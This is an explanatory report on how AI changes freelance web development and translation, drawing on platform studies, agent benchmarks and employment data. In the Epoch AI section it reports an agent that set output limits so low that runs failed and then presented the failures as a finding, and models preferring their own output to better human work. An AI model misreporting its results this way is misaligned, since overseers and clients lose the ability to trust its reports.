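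AI gives freelancers a reason to keep bidding when their chances of winning get worse, because finishing a job faster raises what they gain from it. A freelancer who values their time at $20 an hour gains $200 from a $600 job that takes 20 hours, and $280 if AI cuts the time to 16 hours. A one-in-28 chance of winning the faster job is therefore worth as much as a one-in-20 chance of winning the slower one. The timing is consistent with this, since posts dropped immediately after the release while bids declined only gradually.

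Competition increased most in programming:

| Change relative to less exposed work | Programming | Other exposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Job posts | −18% | −21% |
| Bids | −8% | −21% |
| Value of completed contracts | −24% | −29% |
| Bids per post | +22% | +9% |

The differences in posts and contract value between the two columns could be due to chance, but the differences in bids and bids per post are statistically significant. Clients therefore cut back on programming about as much as on other exposed work, while freelancers kept bidding for it.

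The results for scripting languages are the most relevant to web developers, since JavaScript is one of them. Posts for this work fell by 17 percent, but bids didn't fall significantly, and bids per post rose by 24 percent, compared with 20 percent for compiled languages. Liu and colleagues suggest that scripting languages are easier for newcomers to learn than compiled ones. Competition also grew much more in low-budget submarkets (28 percent) than in high-budget ones (9 percent).

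By comparison, Teutloff and colleagues' estimate of the rise in applicants per post was only 7 percent for complementary work, which includes most programming.

### What freelancers gained by moving into programming

The number of newly registered freelancers fell in exposed submarkets, by about as much in programming as elsewhere, so new registrations do not explain why programming kept more of its bidders. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing freelancers moved into programming from other trades. But programmers already on the platform might also have bid more often, especially once AI could write their proposals.

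The researchers followed 132,260 freelancers who bid on jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release. They were 6.7 percent of all bidders but sent about 60 percent of the bids. For each job a freelancer bid on, the researchers calculated the share of required skills that involved programming. This share averaged 32 percent over the whole period and rose by about 5 percentage points after the release.

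The change is modest, and the study doesn't trace which trade people came from. The average may have risen because some translators switched entirely to programming, or because many people who already did some programming dropped their other work.

The freelancers who moved towards programming were mostly those who already had clients. Among freelancers with a perfect rating, the programming share rose by 7 percentage points more for those most exposed to AI than for those least exposed. For everyone else, the difference was 1.4 percentage points. Freelancers who had earned nothing before ChatGPT did not move towards programming. Three quarters of the freelancers had no reviews, so "low-skilled" in this study largely means not yet rated by a client.

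Changing trades seems to have protected incomes more than it raised them. Among freelancers with earlier earnings, those who changed trades earned about 12 percent more per bid, relative to people who worked only in less exposed fields. Their total earnings rose by about 7 percent, which could be due to chance. Those who stayed dependent on exposed work lost about a fifth of their earnings, an estimated $1,230 a year for people who averaged $493 a month.

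The comparison probably overstates the benefit of moving into programming. The study counts any increase in a freelancer's programming share as a move, and about two thirds of the monthly records come from freelancers in that group. More adaptable freelancers may also have done better whether or not they took up programming. When the researchers included people with no earlier earnings, the gain per bid shrank to less than 1 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

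### Translators changed fields and developers bid on cheaper jobs

Another study of bidding, described in the online publication Knowledge at Wharton, covers 312,143 freelancers and about 6.6 million monthly records. Freelancers who had been active for at least three months before ChatGPT's release sent 51 to 62 percent fewer bids afterwards, and the drop lasted nearly a year. Total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady.

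AI alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, because the decline occurred "across the board", including in work that AI hardly affected. Any fixed group of freelancers will also send fewer bids over time as some find permanent jobs or give up. The differences between fields are better evidence of AI's effect.

The article is based on an early version of *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024), which separates two kinds of pressure. Where clients posted less work, as in translation and copywriting, freelancers changed fields or left the platform. Where more people competed for the work, as in software development, freelancers were more likely to stay in their field but bid on cheaper jobs, and the share of their bids on contracts above $1,000 fell.

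The number of people bidding for software work rose markedly even though demand was less affected, as in the 100-website example. The rise was largest among international freelancers, who may have used AI to overcome a language barrier or a lack of formal training. Liu and colleagues also found that programming became more crowded, but they found no such inflow of new programmers. The studies therefore differ on where the extra bidders came from, and neither shows how many used to be translators.

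The journal version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, reports that freelancers who were more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and towards higher-value contracts. It compares freelancers by their exposure to AI, while the earlier result about cheaper jobs compares them by how many new rivals they faced, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A translator whose small jobs have disappeared has mostly large ones left to bid on, while a developer with more rivals may accept smaller jobs.

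The two research teams also disagree about who changes fields. In the journal version of their study, Yiu and colleagues found that highly skilled freelancers were less likely to move, because they had more specialised knowledge to give up. Liu and colleagues found that the best-rated freelancers moved most. But Yiu and colleagues judged skill by the level of the jobs a person had completed, so a freelancer with a few good reviews for simple work could count as highly skilled in Liu and colleagues' study but not in theirs.

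### Proposals, profiles and price

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how clients chose between bids for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, such as designing a website. Before language models, a proposal that closely matched the client's post was a useful sign of the worker's quality, because it took effort to write and better workers were more willing to make that effort. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250.

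In April 2023 the platform introduced an AI tool that writes proposals. As language models spread, clients became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and these proposals no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

The researchers then simulated how the market from before language models would have worked without informative proposals. Wages fell by 5 percent and clients hired for 1.5 percent fewer posts. Workers in the top fifth by ability won jobs 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Better workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't match the lowest bids, and clients could tell little about their ability from ratings and other visible characteristics. Clients gained less than 1 percent overall, because the cheaper workers they hired were also less able.

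The simulation isolates one effect of AI and leaves out any productivity gain. Clients could also find other ways to judge quality, such as paid trial tasks. But the simulation shows that AI can push developers to compete on price even if it writes none of their code.

Siddiq and Zhang found in Upwork data that a freelancer's record has become a weaker predictor of demand, and they also measured the role of price. They downloaded all searchable profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 workers who had started a contract in 2022 and listed a job category. For each quarter from early 2021 to early 2026, they predicted how many contracts each worker would get from the worker's self-description, education and experience, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate.

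To measure each kind's contribution, the researchers ran the prediction with every possible combination of the four and averaged the difference that adding each one made. They then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in categories with high and low exposure to AI. In translation, the most exposed category, the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent and that of skills and reputation fell by 7.8 percent. In the last four quarters, price's contribution rose by 1.8 percent and that of skills and reputation fell by 10.1 percent.

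These percentages describe changes in predicted contracts, so they don't mean clients cared 7.8 percent less about skills. A profile's text reveals the worker's trade, and when clients order less translation, the model predicts fewer contracts for people whose profiles mention translation. The contribution of the text would therefore fall even if clients chose between translators exactly as before. Translation contracts fell by about 7 percent relative to unexposed work, and Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the combined decline follows automatically from that.

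Comparing workers with strong and weak profiles is therefore more convincing. The gap in contracts between the two groups narrowed by 6.2 percent more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. This fits Hui and colleagues' finding that top freelancers lost more work. Demand also shifted from expensive workers to cheaper ones. The shift was 3.2 percent over the whole period, which could be due to chance, and 7.9 percent in the last four quarters.

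Even the later shift is uncertain. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 job categories, about one shuffle in eight produced a change in demand between expensive and cheap workers at least as large as the real one. Only one in 200 matched both that change and the narrowing of the gap between strong and weak profiles.

Because the study uses profiles from a single date, it counts a translator who became a web developer in 2023 as a web developer from 2021 onwards, so it can't detect changes of trade. It also leaves out anyone who closed their account before March 2026. It has only one posted rate per worker, so a translator who cut their rate from $40 to $20 in 2024 appears to have charged $20 throughout. The rates workers received on hourly contracts were fairly stable, which makes this error less serious. But the study can only show that clients moved towards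 cheaper workers, not that anyone lowered their prices.

The findings also apply more to translators than to web developers. Translation has an exposure score of 0.80, compared with 0.31 for front-end development and only 0.05 for full-stack development (work on both the visible site and its server). The researchers assume that effects grow in proportion to the score, so their estimates imply that the effect on front-end developers is about two fifths of the effect on translators, and the effect on full-stack developers is close to zero.

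### Whether faster developers earn more

In Liu and colleagues' data, developers faced more competition than before, and the total value of programming contracts fell by about a quarter relative to work less exposed to AI. The argument that developers win more work because AI makes them faster assumes that competition stays about the same. Programmers as a group did not gain, although individual developers could have, as the established ones in Qiao and colleagues' study appear to have done.

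Most of the measured loss came from clients posting fewer jobs, not from lower budgets. The average budget in exposed submarkets rose by about 6 percent relative to the others, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and programming budgets did not change differently from the rest. Clients set these budgets before they see any bids, so final prices may still have fallen.

Evidence of actual price cuts comes mainly from freelancers' own accounts. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, a former graphic designer from Bangladesh said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5. He said logos now sell for $1 to $3, and blamed first inexperienced newcomers, then templates and AI. Another freelancer said that clients offered less by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too," which a client can say without having tried. None of the nine interviewees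 in development described pressure on prices, so it may be more common in design and marketing.

Freelancers can also try to maintain their income by offering more services. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, found that freelancers on Freelancer.com listed a median of 59 skills before they first bid on a job related to ChatGPT and 66 afterwards. Adding a skill to a profile takes seconds, so the count measures what freelancers offer more than what they can do.

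A developer whose time and price per job both fall by 20 percent needs 25 percent more jobs to keep the same income. If bids per post have also risen by 22 percent, as in Liu and colleagues' estimate for programming, the developer has to send about 53 percent more bids to win those jobs. AI makes the extra proposals quick to write, but if every developer sends 53 percent more, bids per post rise again and nobody's chances of winning a job improve.

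## AI agents that build whole websites

Competition among web developers matters less if a shop owner can get a website without hiring one. When Qiao and colleagues argued that ChatGPT could not complete a web project, ChatGPT answered one request at a time, so the owner would have had to divide the project into requests, copy the code into files and work out why it failed. An AI agent does all of this itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can create a website and then check that its features work.

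AI can therefore plan at least part of a web project. Whether clients still need developers depends on how often the finished site is good enough to use, and on who notices when it isn't.

### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

The Remote Labor Index is the test closest to freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Scale Labs built it from real commissions in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index's 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total. An agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

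The first two scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The other three come from Anthropic's comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
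| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The best score has doubled roughly every three months. It can't do so for much longer, since the scale ends at 100 percent.

Testers gave Fable 5 favourable conditions, including a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and $150 worth of AI use, where most models got $50. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the reviewer approved the work or the budget ran out. A shop owner who types a request into an ordinary subscription will probably get less from the same model.

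These figures allow a rough calculation of when a client should try AI first. The average project in the index cost $600. Suppose a client spends $150 on an AI attempt and hires a freelancer for the full $600 if it fails. With a probability of success *p*, the expected cost is

150 + (1 − p) × 600

This is less than $600 only if *p* is above 25 percent. At Fable 5's rate the client would expect to pay $655, more than by hiring a freelancer straight away. At Fable 5.2's rate the expected cost is about $502. Trying the agent first therefore saves money with Fable 5.2, though not with Fable 5, provided that the newer model doesn't need a larger budget. It probably doesn't, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price than the previous version's.

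But the client saves only $98, and a few hours of giving instructions and checking the work can easily cancel that out. The calculation also assumes that the client can tell a good result from a bad one.

How well the index applies to websites is less clear. The rates in the table cover all fields together. The rate for web apps is probably higher, since the Center for AI Safety lists coding among the kinds of work that take current models minutes and people hours. But the average web job in Qiao and colleagues' records cost $2,226, so the projects in the index are more like small websites than the online store.

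The agents also start with a written account of what the client wants, which a shop owner may not have. For the online store, finding that out and writing it down takes 12 of the 100 hours. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI can do a whole profession.

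### Job length and difficulty

SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI published in February 2025, covers only software work. It contains more than 1,400 jobs that the expense-tracking company Expensify offered on Upwork, ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature and worth $1 million in total. In some jobs, a model writes code, which automated tests check by operating the app as a user would. In the others, it chooses among freelancers' technical proposals and gets credit for picking the one that the original manager picked. The best model solved about a quarter of the coding jobs at launch, and by November 2025 one of OpenAI's coding models solved about four fifths.

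Each of these coding jobs changes one thing in an existing app, and the tests define success in advance. The jobs are much more like fixing the button that covers the price on phones than building the online store. The scores suggest that AI can do much of the small repair work that new freelancers rely on to build a reputation.

METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to models and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The online store, a 100-hour job, would take a developer about twelve working days.

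Developers may be at risk before the horizon reaches twelve days, because the same analysis failed when the Center for AI Safety tried it on the Remote Labor Index. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer, and the models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

This is a problem for the idea that a web project is safe because it has many steps. Length and number of steps usually go together, though they aren't the same. If planning protects developers, it must be because some steps call for judgment that AI lacks, so a long project made up of routine steps would have little protection.

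### Where agents fell short at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tested models on its own employees' work, where judgment matters more. In an earlier attempt, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one of its researchers asked AI to rebuild the web interface of an economic model and move an article from Google Docs to the organisation's website. The AI failed all of his tasks.

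Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test from October, in which six models each received 11 tasks in five areas. One area was building interactive data tools, which are small web projects. Each model got a Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

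A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, among newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data center.

A model that meets 82 percent of the criteria may have finished less than 82 percent of the work. Discussing the October scores in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that an employee who handed in such work would have to revise it. Someone still has to find and fix each mistake.

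Some of the mistakes were hard to find. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Similarly, an agent that runs a shop's website could let the checkout page expire after 30 seconds and then report that customers had lost interest in the products.

In the November test, models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. The models in October did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended ones. These results support part of Qiao and colleagues' explanation, because the remaining weakness is in deciding what is worth making and whether the result is good.

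Epoch AI's standard is probably higher than that of many small businesses, which would accept a simple site that a research organisation would send back. During the project, the researchers removed basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task. AI seems to take over tasks one at a time, each when its output no longer needs repair.

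### What a client without a developer still has to do

A shop owner who orders a site from an AI agent has to decide what the site should do. The agent can ask questions, but it may also make decisions without mentioning them. If the owner doesn't specify whether prices include sales tax, for example, the agent may choose without asking. The site will work either way, so the owner may not notice the choice until a tax adviser points it out.

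The owner must also notice faults, and AI is a poor substitute for a person here. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens the deliverables and decides whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it on older models until its acceptance rate matched that of the human evaluators, about 3 percent. Then they applied it to newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
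|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 results that the judge accepted. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but it is less useful to a client who wants to know whether one particular site works.

The researchers think the judge fails because checking a project takes the same computer skills as doing it. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which only someone who opened the 3D file could tell. The Washington Post (2026) describes a project closer to web work, an interactive dashboard of World Happiness Report data. Earlier models' results for that project looked adequate only at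 first glance.

Companies seem to be aware of the problem. On Upwork, interest in freelancers who test software rose by 19 percent in November 2025. The platform's chief operating officer, Anthony Kappus, said that companies "aren’t confident the resulting code is ready to ship". One month's rise on one platform may be noise, but AI-written code ought to create this kind of demand.

Security faults are the hardest for an owner to see. Many AI site builders produce pages that run in the visitor's browser and fetch data directly from an online database, using a key that anybody can read in the page's code. This is safe only if the database limits each visitor to their own records. Otherwise, a stranger can copy the key and download the whole customer table.

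In 2025 an employee of Replit and a colleague scanned 1,645 sites made with Lovable, a competitor of Replit, and found this kind of security hole in 170 of them (about 10 percent). The same year the security company Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 language models, and 45 percent of the results contained a known type of security flaw. Newer models wrote code that worked more often but was no safer. Both companies had a commercial interest in these results, and models have improved a lot since then. AI can also find security holes, as it did in OpenSSL, but a site's owner has to know to ask for a check.

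Paying a developer to check the site is therefore worthwhile only for some sites. A ten-hour check costs $290 at $29 an hour, the average rate of the web developers in Qiao and colleagues' data. If the check removes a 10 percent chance of exposing customers' data, it pays off when a leak would cost the shop more than $2,900. An online store with a few thousand customers could easily lose that much, but a single page with opening hours and a map holds no customer data.

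Finally, the site needs maintenance. Payment companies change their systems, domain names expire, and the site's software needs updates. An agent can fix most of these problems when asked, so the owner's main task is to notice them, for example when orders stop arriving. A freelancer with a maintenance contract may notice them sooner.

Even if these duties keep a developer involved, they may not provide much work. Suppose the owner of the online store lets an agent build it, then hires a developer for ten hours to check the security and another ten to look after the site in its first months. The developer is still essential but, at the same hourly rate, earns a fifth of what the original job paid.

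### Office workers who do their own web work

People outside the profession already appear to do some developers' work. OpenAI classified work-related messages from ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups by which occupation traditionally does each task. Of the messages that were not about general tasks such as writing emails, 43.5 percent concerned another occupation's work. Engineering tasks, which include programming and fixing computer problems, made up 7.4 percent of all messages from people in other fields. Only marketing tasks made up a larger share of outsiders' messages, at 8.9 percent.

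Designers relied on AI for engineering the most. Of their messages about specific occupations' tasks, 28 percent were about engineering. A designer who can turn a drawing into a working page may no longer need a developer, which could explain some of the lost front-end work.

Among people with typical levels of use, tasks from other occupations made up 18.9 percent of messages in workspaces with two to five accounts, compared with 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. People in small businesses often have no specialist to ask, so their alternative is to hire one or do without. The difference is modest, and there was no clear pattern among the heaviest users.

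OpenAI counted messages rather than finished work, so twenty failed attempts to fix a contact form count for more than one successful one. It did not observe whether anyone used the results or had a specialist check them. "Engineering" is much broader than web development, and requests to troubleshoot computer applications made up only 6.1 percent of the engineering messages from other fields. Translators were not among the eight groups, so the data can't show whether people replace developers as readily as they replace translators.

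Upwork maintains that "vibe coding" has not replaced the need to hire freelancers for web design and development, and notes that most of the skills in highest demand have stayed the same. This is consistent with the shrinking share of web development in Chin and colleagues' figures, because a skill can remain among the most in demand even if clients order much less of it. Together, the two results suggest that self-service is reducing web work but is far from eliminating it.

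### Web developer jobs outside platforms

Demand for salaried developers also fell, though AI was not the first cause. On the job site Indeed, US advertisements for software developers more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below their pre-pandemic level by mid-2025. The fall began months before ChatGPT's release. Companies had hired heavily as customers moved online during the pandemic, and many ended up with more developers than they needed. The US Federal Reserve also raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent in 2023, which made it expensive to fund software that would pay off only years later.

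Differences by age indicate AI's role better. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. To account for high interest rates, which should make a company cut back on all kinds of staff, the study then compared young workers within the same companies. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell about 13 percent relative to that of young workers in the least exposed. Over-hiring could explain part of this decline, since a company that had taken on too many junior programmers would stop recruiting them but continue to recruit others.

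The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that employment of web developers and digital designers would grow by 7 percent between 2024 and 2034, faster than employment overall. The projection relies largely on past trends and predates the agents that now complete two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Still, the bureau did not expect web development to shrink as translation has.

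Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot accounts for interest rates and over-hiring more convincingly. The companies that could buy Copilot early faced the same interest rates as those that had to wait, and nothing suggests that they had hired more freely in the pandemic. Copilot therefore probably caused the fall in technical hiring among the early adopters. This fall mainly hurts job seekers, including freelancers who hope to leave the platforms for a salaried job.
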